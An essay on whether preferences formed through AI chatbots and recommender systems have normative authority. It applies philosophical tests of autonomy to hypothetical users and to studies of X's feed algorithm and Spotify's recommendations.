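# Whether preferences produced by AI systems carry normative authority

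## What gives a preference authority, and how to test it

People who use AI systems for long stretches sometimes develop new preferences. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much weight these preferences deserve. The question belongs to an older debate about personal autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by motives that are one's own. It has become practical because many people now find music, get news and make plans through chatbots and recommender systems (software that selects and orders the items a person sees).

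Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper, starts using a chatbot for help with spreadsheets. Within a few weeks she is talking to it most evenings, first about work and then about other things. Five months later she wants to leave her job and train as a garden designer, which she had never considered before. The chatbot never lied to her, and nobody set out to steer her toward garden design. Her sister wonders whether the change would make her happy, and her husband has to decide whether to go along with it. The chatbot's next answer about money will serve either her current career or the one she now wants.

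A preference, here, is a lasting tendency to want or favour one thing over another, so a passing urge to buy a spade doesn't count. A preference has normative authority if it gives someone, whether its holder or another person, a reason to act on it.

### Three kinds of authority

Ruth's sister is treating the preference as evidence of what is good for Ruth. People who want something have usually noticed something attractive in it, and they know their own tastes better than outsiders do. This evidence can mislead, and better evidence can outweigh it.

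She has a claim to her husband's respect. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, base such claims on the human capacity for self-determination. Because people can form their own view of what matters and act on it, others have a duty to let them. This duty is strong, and only weightier considerations can override it. It does not end just because the husband has grounds for thinking the plan is a poor one.

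A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their words, choices or ratings and acts on the result. If the chatbot is one, somebody has to decide whether it should try to fulfil Ruth's new wish.

A preference can have one of these kinds of authority and lack another. A man who gets seasick but puts his savings into a boat gives his friends little evidence that the boat will be good for him, yet they have no right to cancel the sale. A four-year-old who keeps asking for the dog gives his parents excellent evidence about what comforts him, but he has no claim to decide whether the family keeps a dog. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes a case about targets. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are decent evidence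 about the users' immediate welfare, but they are a bad target for the system because the question left out the writers' claims.

Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), point out that nobody can form an intention without treating her own judgment about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should take someone else's advice. So Ruth cannot suspend her authority over herself while others examine it. They add that this authority is merely the form of self-government. A person can have it while other forces make her decisions, like a figurehead president.

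### What has changed: a belief, a taste, an opinion or a goal

Ruth may not have a new preference. Perhaps she had wanted outdoor work for years but assumed that retraining would cost forty thousand pounds, until the chatbot told her about a part-time course for a tenth of that. In that case, her choice changed because a belief changed, not because she cares about different things, so the belief is what needs checking. If she learned that the course did not exist, she would abandon the new choice herself. A rough way to tell a changed belief from a changed preference is to imagine correcting the belief. If the choice would then revert, it came from the belief. Otherwise, there is something more behind it.

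Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar line for AI systems. When people learn facts, or think harder about what they already value, a system can in principle aim at the preferences they would have if they were better informed. But in genuine value change, which can come through drift, a deliberate decision or a transforming experience, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Some common cases are hard to classify. Suppose Ruth spends a Saturday digging a neighbour's flower beds and loves it. We could say that she discovered a taste she had all along or that she developed a new one, and her behaviour may not show which is right.

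The word "preference" also covers different things. Tastes are tendencies to enjoy or choose certain experiences, such as cottage gardens or techno, and a person's own enjoyment is nearly the final authority on them. People who hold an opinion about what matters (that visible work is worth more than a good salary, or that a country should admit more migrants) think it is correct, so it can be argued for or against, and other people may have a stake in it. Goals commit time and money, and pursuing one closes off others. Ruth may have acquired all of these at once. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences more finely, into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and they review evidence that these layers coexist and conflict. For example, someone can want an evening on the sofa and also want to be a person who finishes courses.

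### Why an outside cause is not enough

Ruth's plan came from outside her, but that is not enough reason to dismiss it, because every preference has outside causes. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that "no person is self-made". Nobody picks their country, first language or traditions, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg remarked in a passage that Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) quote in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*. This shaping continues in adulthood. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, and others in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate rather than the equivalent death rate. If an outside cause disqualified a preference, it would also disqualify Ruth's earlier contentment with bookkeeping and her husband's wish that she stay put. Incompatibilist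 philosophers accept something like this, and hold that a motive does not express a person's authority if events beyond her control determined it. But their view gives them no way to rank a chatbot's effect below a grandmother's. We therefore need to ask which outside causes undermine a preference's authority, and how. The answer could support either the parity view, on which AI influence should meet the same standards as other social influence and often does, or the distinctiveness view, on which features of AI influence give a special reason to distrust the preferences it produces.

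Philosophers have worried for decades about adaptive preferences, which people form in response to a narrow range of options. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum pointed out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Rubel and colleagues describe an employee whose boss finds her so useful in her current job that he keeps promoting others. She comes to think that the management jobs are unattractive anyway, with their long hours and unfamiliar people. Her preference is real, and may even make her days easier, but it comes more from her lack of options than from the merits of the jobs. It is therefore weak evidence of what is good for her, and does little to justify leaving her options as they are. Adaptation is not a fault in itself, though. If a runner loses a leg and grows to love chess, few people would discount the love of chess. It seems to matter whether someone narrowed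 the options unfairly, and whether the preference would last if the options widened.

Five tests distinguish more finely among the outside causes of a preference. Most of them come from philosophers who were not writing about AI, but Kanwal and Tran propose an overlapping list for AI systems. They say that changes in people's values should be coherent, survive reflection, rest on good information, be free of manipulation and leave people more capable than before. These tests should not be too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, the standing of someone who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps few people or none reach. Basic autonomy protects adults from unchecked paternalism, so an account that denied it to most of them would be a bad one. By the same reasoning, a preference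 should lose authority by degrees, and failing one test is a reason to look at the others.

### Reflective endorsement

A preference passes the test of reflective endorsement if the person who has it thinks it over, approves of it, and wants it to guide her actions.

The idea comes from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971), which distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The most important second-order desires are second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire leads to action. The willing addict is delighted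 with the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Somebody who scrolls through a feed at one in the morning, wishing she did not want to, resembles the unwilling addict, so her scrolling is weak evidence of what is good for her. Ruth passes this test easily because she is pleased to have found an ambition.

Perhaps Ruth passes Frankfurt's test too easily, because it depends only on the structure of the will, not its history. In a footnote, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict, and concludes that the addict may still be fully responsible for taking the drug. Responsibility is different from authority, but the example shows how little a desire's origin matters in his theory. The test's best-known weakness is therefore that whatever shapes a preference can also shape the person's approval of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article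 on moral and political autonomy notes that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgments as badly as her everyday decisions. And checking that approval with a further approval starts an infinite regress. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. That stops the regress, but a skilled manipulator could instil decisiveness too. The problem in Ruth's case is more mundane, since she did most of her thinking-over in conversation with the chatbot that had encouraged the plan.

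### The disclosure test

If reflection alone ignores where a preference came from, one remedy is to add a disclosure test. A preference passes if the person would keep it after learning what produced it.

The source is Christman's historical account of autonomy. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out its three conditions. First, the person did not resist the growth of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, her failure to resist does not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception. For Ruth, disclosure might mean learning that the company had tuned the chatbot to raise engagement, measured by clicks, replies, time spent and the like. She might also learn that personalization, which fits a message or selection to data about the person receiving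 it, kept bringing the talk back to gardens because gardens kept her typing. If she still wants to enrol after hearing all that, her preference has survived the disclosure.

Christman's condition and the simpler question about keeping the preference can give different answers. A man who took up Bach to impress a girlfriend might have resisted at nineteen had he seen what was happening, but at fifty he would not give Bach up. The simpler question is closer to Robert Young's 1980 proposal, and it handles this case better. Christman's objection to Young is that conditioning can be so strong that its victim embraces a preference even after learning where it came from. Christman's second condition rules out such cases in principle, but applying it requires already knowing which factors inhibit reflection.

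Mele observed that Christman's rationality requirement covered only reflection on how the desire developed, and reports that Christman wanted it to cover the person's present state as well. In later work, which Rubel and colleagues summarise, Christman shifted to whether a person would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection, under a range of conditions, on how she came by it. This version is more usable, though having the chatbot ask her once would prove little.

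### The manner of influence

One test of a preference's authority is how the person came to hold it, which can differ between people with the same preference. A preference passes if the influence behind it worked through reasons and experience that the person could weigh. It fails to the extent that the influence was manipulation, which works by getting around a person's judgment or exploiting a weakness in it.

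Buss and Westlund describe two families of theory that support the test. On reasons-responsive accounts, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. Other accounts require that she be able to reason about her motives, assessing each one against her other beliefs and desires and adjusting it. On this second view, someone whose schooling had destroyed her ability to question her own attitudes would be governed by her teachers.

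Both families suggest checking whether the influence would have pushed the other way if the facts had been different. Suppose the chatbot would have been just as warm if Ruth had proposed breeding ostriches. Then its warmth carried no information about garden design, even if everything it said was true. A friend who talks her out of one plan and into another gives her more information.

Nobody has a satisfactory account of which influences threaten self-government. Buss and Westlund object that a theory that merely stipulates that certain influences interfere with reasoning doesn't explain why those influences threaten self-government and others do not. Many respectable influences don't work through argument. Aristotle thought that moral education trains desire through habit, and children learn to like olives by eating them. The test therefore allows for experience as well as reasons, but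 a week spent playing a compulsive game is also experience. One could reply that the person must be able to weigh the experience, but then we would have to explain what weighing involves.

### Freedom to revise or leave

A preference could have formed in an unobjectionable way and still persist only because the person has nowhere else to go. It passes this test if she is really able to change her mind, act otherwise and leave the relationship in which the preference arose, without consequences she couldn't bear.

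The test adapts ideas from Joseph Raz and Marina Oshana, whose views Rubel and colleagues compare. For Raz, autonomy requires a variety of worthwhile options, so someone who can choose only between bland food now and bland food later lacks autonomy over her diet. Oshana's main example is the "angel of the house", a woman who has thought about her subservience in marriage, values it and finds her life gratifying, but lacks the skills and standing to live any other way. Oshana denies that this woman is autonomous. In Oshana's view, a successful professional who longs for that same life but never manages to live it is autonomous, even though she is at odds with her own values. Raz and Oshana are judging whether people are autonomous. The narrower claim here is that a single preference has more authority if the person could drop it but keeps it than if she is stuck with it.

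Small obstacles to leaving a piece of software can add up. Companion AI, meaning chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, is one example. A user may have built up years of shared history that she cannot move to another service, and if she has let other friendships lapse in the meantime, leaving will make her lonely.

Critics object that a requirement of this kind condemns freely chosen submission. A woman who enters a strict religious order after long thought gives up much of her power to live otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral and political autonomy, denying her autonomy for that reason threatens the concept's neutrality between ways of life. Some attachments are also so deep that a person could not choose to give them up. A parent's love for a child is usually like this, and people don't think less of it for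 that. The test therefore works well when the obstacle to giving something up is external, such as lost data or lost income, but badly when the obstacle is the strength of the attachment itself.

### Whether satisfying the preference does the person good

Nothing so far shows that garden design will suit Ruth. A preference passes the last test if her life goes better with it satisfied than without. The standard for "better" must be something other than the fact that she wants it, because otherwise every preference would pass.

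Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on a long line of critics, including Sen and Nussbaum, who object to equating a person's welfare with her preferences. They treat reported preferences as information about what matters. They also distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only the person's own good, from all-things-considered preferences, which reflect everything she cares about. Someone who wants to give a kidney to a stranger may be acting against her own interest, so her wish can fail a test of whether it serves her welfare and still have its full claim on others' respect.

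One sign that a preference lacks authority is a gap between wanting and liking. Wanting is the drive to seek an experience and liking is the pleasure it gives, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who opens an app forty times a day but enjoys only three of the visits gives a recommender plenty of engagement data that is poor evidence of what is good for her.

The test's weakness is the choice of judge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions, and when an AI system might resist a user's request for the sake of her long-term good. A company that decided gardening was bad for bookkeepers would have no obvious right to act on that conclusion. Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider self-determination one of the most important constituents of well-being, so on their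 view steering someone away from a bad choice takes something good from her.

### Value learners and the baseline

Value learners do not ordinarily apply any of these tests. Many rely on revealed preference, meaning a preference that one infers from what a person does rather than from what she says. In the commonest model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain and criticise, the probability that a person makes a choice *c* is

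P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the utility, or degree of preference satisfaction, that she expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random; as β grows without limit, she always picks the best. The learner infers U from her choices, but the formula has no term for how she came to have those preferences. If Ruth asks about soil types every night, the learner infers that she values gardening, whether she has dreamed of gardens since childhood or picked up the idea from the learner's own suggestions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that in the second case, a system that satisfies revealed preferences is shaping people rather than serving them.

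A learner would need a baseline to detect the difference. The baseline is the preferences the person would have had without the influence, and nobody can observe it directly. Experimenters can estimate a group's average baseline by withholding the influence from a comparable group, but Ruth's own baseline is a guess that depends on what would have taken the chatbot's place. Without the chatbot, she might have gone on as before, talked more to her sister, or watched a television series about gardens and ended up on the same course. Her baseline preferences would also have had outside causes. Distance from the baseline measures how much an influence changed someone's preferences, but does not show whether the change was for the worse.

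## Political opinions and the feed algorithm on X

One of the best estimates of how far a recommender moves a group from its baseline comes from a study of political opinions on X (Twitter until July 2023). In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab listed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab added posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a recommender ordered all the posts. Researchers paid people to stick to one tab for about seven weeks. Those who switched from "Following" to "For you" ended up with somewhat more conservative opinions than those who stayed on "Following".

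### How a recommender ranks a feed

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) describes feed ranking in four stages, following Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. Moderation removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation narrows the remaining posts, possibly millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each candidate by how engaging the user is likely to find it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, for instance so that one author doesn't fill the screen.

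X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A walk-through of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, describes how the stages work there. The system gathers a few thousand candidates, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about this particular user, such as the chance that she will like it, reply to it or report it, and the number of seconds she will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With only five of the terms, the score is

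S = 0.5·P(like) + 5·P(reply) + 20·P(copy link) + 0.004·(seconds of viewing) − 234·P(report)

Suppose the candidate posts include a local newspaper's report on the council budget and an activist's furious post about crime. The user follows the newspaper but not the activist. The predictions below are invented, but the weights are X's.

| Prediction | Weight | Budget report | Crime post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
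| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Chance of copying the link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0 | 0.0002 |

The budget report scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.23. The crime post scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.047, or about 0.45. X then multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, which lowers the crime post to 0.34. It still ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. The reply term accounts for most of the gap. The large negative weight on reports has less effect than its size suggests because reports are rare. In this example, the crime post would tie with the budget report if the predicted chance of a report rose to about 8 in 10,000.

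The weights change often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 a few months later. The weights that Twitter published in spring 2023, shortly before the experiment, favoured conversation even more heavily. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet.

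All these predictions are about what the user will do. A reply calling a post a disgrace counts as much as one thanking the poster. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires because the behaviour they rely on carries little information about which desires a person approves of.

The formula can't show what happens to people who read the resulting feed for weeks. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that users and the algorithm react to each other, and that understanding this loop takes extensive research and experiments.

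### Seven weeks with the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran such an experiment between July and September 2023, without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 people finished the study. At the start, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the rest.

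Switching it on had several effects. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky;
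- 5.2 points less likely to have cut down their use of X.

When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. That is a small effect by most standards, but it appeared after only seven weeks, and the researchers changed only one setting, which every user could change for free. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect. Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

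Participants' opinions on particular matters changed, but the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these partisan attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The feeds differed more in their sources. News organisations wrote 11.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had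 nearly five times as many likes on average. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), interprets the shift in opinion as a by-product of ranking posts for attention. In his view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the same method might push people the other way in another country or year.

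### Why switching it off changed nothing

For people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one did not significantly change any of the political attitudes. The same three opinions moved by about one percentage point or less. This part of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% followed at least one, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed), and conservative activists in particular. People who switched it off did not change the mix of accounts they followed. The researchers calculated that, after the seven weeks, a purely chronological feed would have shown the first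 group 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it showed people who had never switched. So much of what the algorithm had introduced them to would have stayed in their feeds even if they had gone back to "Following".

The evidence for persistence is indirect. The researchers did not observe anyone switch the algorithm on, use it for seven weeks and then switch it off. They inferred persistence from one group that switched it on and another that switched it off. These groups differed from the start, since using the chronological feed took an active choice. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry. But Gauthier and colleagues concede that people who seek out the chronological feed, the group whose opinions moved, may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

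The follow lists also help to explain an earlier result. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Yet their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

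That conclusion went too far, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Its participants had built their networks of friends, pages and accounts while the algorithm was on, and they kept those networks in the chronological feed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of removing the algorithm from people it had already influenced, which may differ from the effect of having had it in the first place. Given the X result, the null result is now only weak evidence against the idea that Facebook's algorithm shaped opinions in 2020. The X result doesn't prove that idea, because the platforms differ and nobody has published the matching experiment in which Facebook users switch an algorithm on. The null result is also consistent with an older experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized, since leaving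 a platform removes the network as well as the ranking.

### Who wrote the follow list?

Martin, an imaginary participant, uses the chronological feed until July 2023 and follows a cricket club, his local paper and some old colleagues. The researchers then move him to "For you". In August he follows two activists whose posts about crime he has been replying to. When the study ends in September, he returns to "Following", where he still sees the activists' posts. His feed no longer uses a ranking model, and if his sister complains that an algorithm is shaping his views, he can truthfully answer that he chose every account himself.

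His sister also has a point. Martin chose the activists, but only from among people he had come across, and he came across these two because a model predicted he would react to them. Without the experiment, he might never have seen either name.

Defenders of the parity view will say that this is how people come to know anybody. A woman who meets her husband at a party she didn't want to attend doesn't owe her marriage to the host. The party only gave her the chance to meet a man she liked and went on liking. Martin could say the same about the activists, and if he has read them critically for a year, he would have a good case.

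However, a follow list also determines what evidence a person sees next. Martin reads more about crime because he follows the activists, so crime seems more urgent to him and following them seems sensible. Friends can have this effect on each other too, so the effect alone doesn't distinguish the algorithm from a friend. But because of it, the fact that Martin still follows the activists is weak evidence that he would have reached the same opinion by another route. A recommender that treats his follow list as a revealed preference has the same problem as Ruth's chatbot, because it may be learning from its own suggestions.

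### How the new opinions fare on the tests

Gauthier and colleagues studied whether opinions changed, and their study did not cover most of what the tests require. They did not ask participants whether they approved of their opinions on reflection, though the answers might not have told us much. An addict can want a drug and wish that he didn't, but it is hard to believe that crime is the country's most urgent problem and also wish to be rid of that belief. People will therefore nearly always endorse the opinions they hold, which makes reflective endorsement a weaker test for political opinions than for cravings and habits.

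The disclosure test would be more useful. Participants knew which feed they were on, but the researchers did not tell them what it promoted or ask whether, knowing this, they stood by their answers. A future study could do this cheaply by explaining the results to half the participants at the end and then asking everyone the questions again.

Even after disclosure, Martin couldn't tell whether switching had changed his own opinions. He would learn that people who switched as he did were about five percentage points more likely to hold certain opinions, which could mean that one person in twenty changed their mind and the rest stayed as they were. The researchers can't tell him either, because they asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end of the study. Christman's test depends on how a person would respond to the history of their own desire, and an experiment like this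 one supplies only the average history of a group. Martin can at most treat the finding as a reason to check his arguments again.

Participants could weigh the posts they read and agree with or dismiss them, which conditioning doesn't allow. Some may have learned true things that their old feeds had left out. But the algorithm ranked posts by predicted reactions, and would have promoted the opposite opinion just as readily if that had drawn more replies. It also replaced more than half of the posts from news organisations, mostly with entertainment and activism. People who see less reporting and more advocacy have less to check the advocacy against, although reporting isn't always the more accurate of the two. Some of the new opinions may also have rested on changed beliefs, for instance about how common crime is, and would revert if someone corrected those beliefs. None of the study's main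 measures tested factual knowledge, so we don't know whether this happened.

The opinions do well on freedom to revise or leave. Anyone could return to the "Following" feed with one tap and unfollow an activist with another. Opinions did not revert when the algorithm was turned off, but people may have kept them out of conviction or inertia, and neither means they were unable to drop them.

The test of whether the preference does the person good is of little use here, because the experiment had no significant effect on well-being and an opinion about Ukraine mainly affects other people.

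Martin's new opinions therefore have more authority for some purposes than for others. His vote should count like anyone else's, since discounting opinions with a doubtful history would mean examining everyone's. But his opinions are poor evidence of what he would have thought after seeing a fairer sample of the arguments. They are an even worse guide to what the recommender should show him, if it responds to his new interest in crime by sending him more posts about it.

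### What people react to and what they say they want

Asking users what they want to see might solve the recommender's problem. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far users' answers differ from what the feed shows them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then showed each user these tweets in random order and asked about each one, among other questions, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

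The algorithm's tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer, so with politics, people's behavior conflicted with their stated preferences. Across all tweets, though, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations.

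Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each user had said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan because users had mostly removed tweets from the other side and attacks on their own. Attacks on their opponents stayed at about the same level. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that users would have liked to read. Still, the result suggests that favouring one's own side is partly a considered preference, and that a platform can't get rid of it by asking people to think before they answer.

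The algorithm also influences stated preferences. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so over time the ranking also shapes the chronological feed they used as a comparison. In the X experiment, a few months later, this happened within weeks. A user who has spent a summer reading activists' posts may sincerely say she wants more of them.

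### Do recommenders have a theory of preference?

Results like these lend support to a more general criticism in *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026). The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate what users prefer and use the estimate to recommend things that are good for them. This assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that their choices show what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and instead appeals vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in psychology and philosophy have undermined. They doubt that recommenders use real information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they call for an interdisciplinary programme to work out what would count as such information.

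The feeds on Twitter and X illustrate how the justification can fail. It requires that choices reveal preferences, but Milli and colleagues found that people spent more time on a feed whose political posts they said they wanted less. It also requires that satisfying a preference benefits the person, and satisfying a fondness for posts that make her angry may not. Finally, the preference must exist before the recommender starts operating. If the recommender helped to produce the preference, satisfying it may show little more than that the recommender predicts well.

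The best reply is that a tool can be useful before anyone has a complete theory of why. Doctors relieved pain long before they could explain it. On this view, a recommender needs a standard that it has not influenced, and for many purposes there is one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, elicited people's preferences before giving them choices to make with the help of personalized recommendation algorithms. When the algorithm served the user's utility alone, people chose options with a higher expected value. In this experiment, "better for the user" had a definite meaning that the experimenter could check. Much of what recommenders do is similar. Someone looking for a quiet dishwasher knows what she wants before she opens the website, and a recommender that finds her one has helped her, even if philosophers have not settled on a theory of welfare.

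Defenders can also argue that the framework is broader than its critics think. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a user's utility can include concern for other people, and describes ways to combine the preferences of everyone with a stake in the system. But it acknowledges that none of these methods excuses designers from "making consequential normative choices".

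The reply works well for dishwashers, and Khosrowi and Beck could accept it there without conceding much. It is far less convincing for political opinions. A platform could record Martin's views in June and judge his feed only by how well it served the interests he had before he saw it. The recommender would then not be rated well for satisfying wants it had created. But this would also mean treating his June opinions as correct simply because they came first, even though they came partly from a local newspaper and a group of old colleagues. If an activist changed Martin's mind in August by showing him crime figures that his newspaper had ignored, a recommender still based on his June opinions would be serving views he had been right to give up.

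## Musical and cultural taste formed by recommenders and by critics

Carol, an imaginary dental nurse, had listened to nineties soul for most of her life. Then a personalized playlist on her streaming service included a Malian guitar band. She let it play, heard more music like it the following week, and a year later was driving two hours to see similar bands live. Her brother Neil loves the same music, but he discovered it through a late-night radio presenter who played a Malian record every Thursday and told his audience what to listen for.

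Martin's opinions about crime could be false, and he votes on them. Carol's love of a guitar band can't be false in that way, but Neil thinks its origin still matters. He says the presenter taught him to hear the music, whereas a computer just kept playing it to his sister.

### How a streaming service picks a song

Streaming services combine what a listener has played with information about which songs go together. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) describe how Spotify, where they worked, did this. They used word2vec, an algorithm that learns how words are related from the words around them, and treated 850 million playlists as documents and the songs in them as words. The algorithm gave each song a position in a 40-dimensional space, with songs that often share playlists close together. For example, "Yesterday" by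 the Beatles is near John Lennon's "Imagine". A listener's taste profile is the average position of the songs she has played.

Averaging a listener's tastes can misdescribe them. Someone who plays only bluegrass and techno gets a profile somewhere between the two, perhaps close to music she can't stand. Deezer's Daily Mix feature uses groups of artists instead, as *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Its software builds a network of similar artists, divides it into clusters, and matches each user to clusters that suit her but differ from one another. She gets five playlists a day, of fifty tracks each.

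Carol's response to these suggestions becomes data for the next ones. If she lets the Malian track finish, the service will probably suggest more like it, and if she skips it, the service may never suggest that kind of music again. Either way, the service is learning partly from the results of its own suggestions, as X's recommender did with Martin.

### Does the loop narrow what people hear?

Anderson and colleagues measured how varied people's listening was with a generalist-specialist score:

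GS = Σ wⱼ · cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the position of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it, and μ is her average position. The cosine is 1 when a song lies in the same direction as the average, and it shrinks as the angle between them grows, so more varied listening gives a lower score. For example, suppose a listener plays two songs equally often in a two-dimensional space. If the songs are 20 degrees apart, each is 10 degrees from the average and her score is 0.98. If they are 120 degrees apart, her score is 0.5.

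Anderson and colleagues studied more than 100 million Spotify subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. The music people picked for themselves was typically much more varied than the music they heard through recommendations, and people whose listening became more varied over time tended to shift away from recommendations. This doesn't show that recommendations narrowed anybody's taste, since people may turn to them when they want an hour of the same mood. The "recommended" category also included playlists compiled by editors. An earlier study by Datta and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues cite, found that people who took up streaming went on to hear more music, and more varied music. Both results could be right, because a catalogue of 50 million songs can widen someone's listening even if the recommendations are the narrowest part of it.

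Researchers outside streaming services can seldom experiment on them, so many use simulations. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from the real listening histories of 366 Last.fm users between 2006 and 2008. For each new play, a simulated listener either took one of twenty recommended artists or chose independently, and the researchers varied how often each happened. They tested eight recommenders, retraining each on the results every month for two simulated years. By the end, listeners who relied more on recommendations spread their plays more evenly across artists. But within each run, plays became less evenly spread over time, however much listeners relied on recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop steadily erodes diversity.

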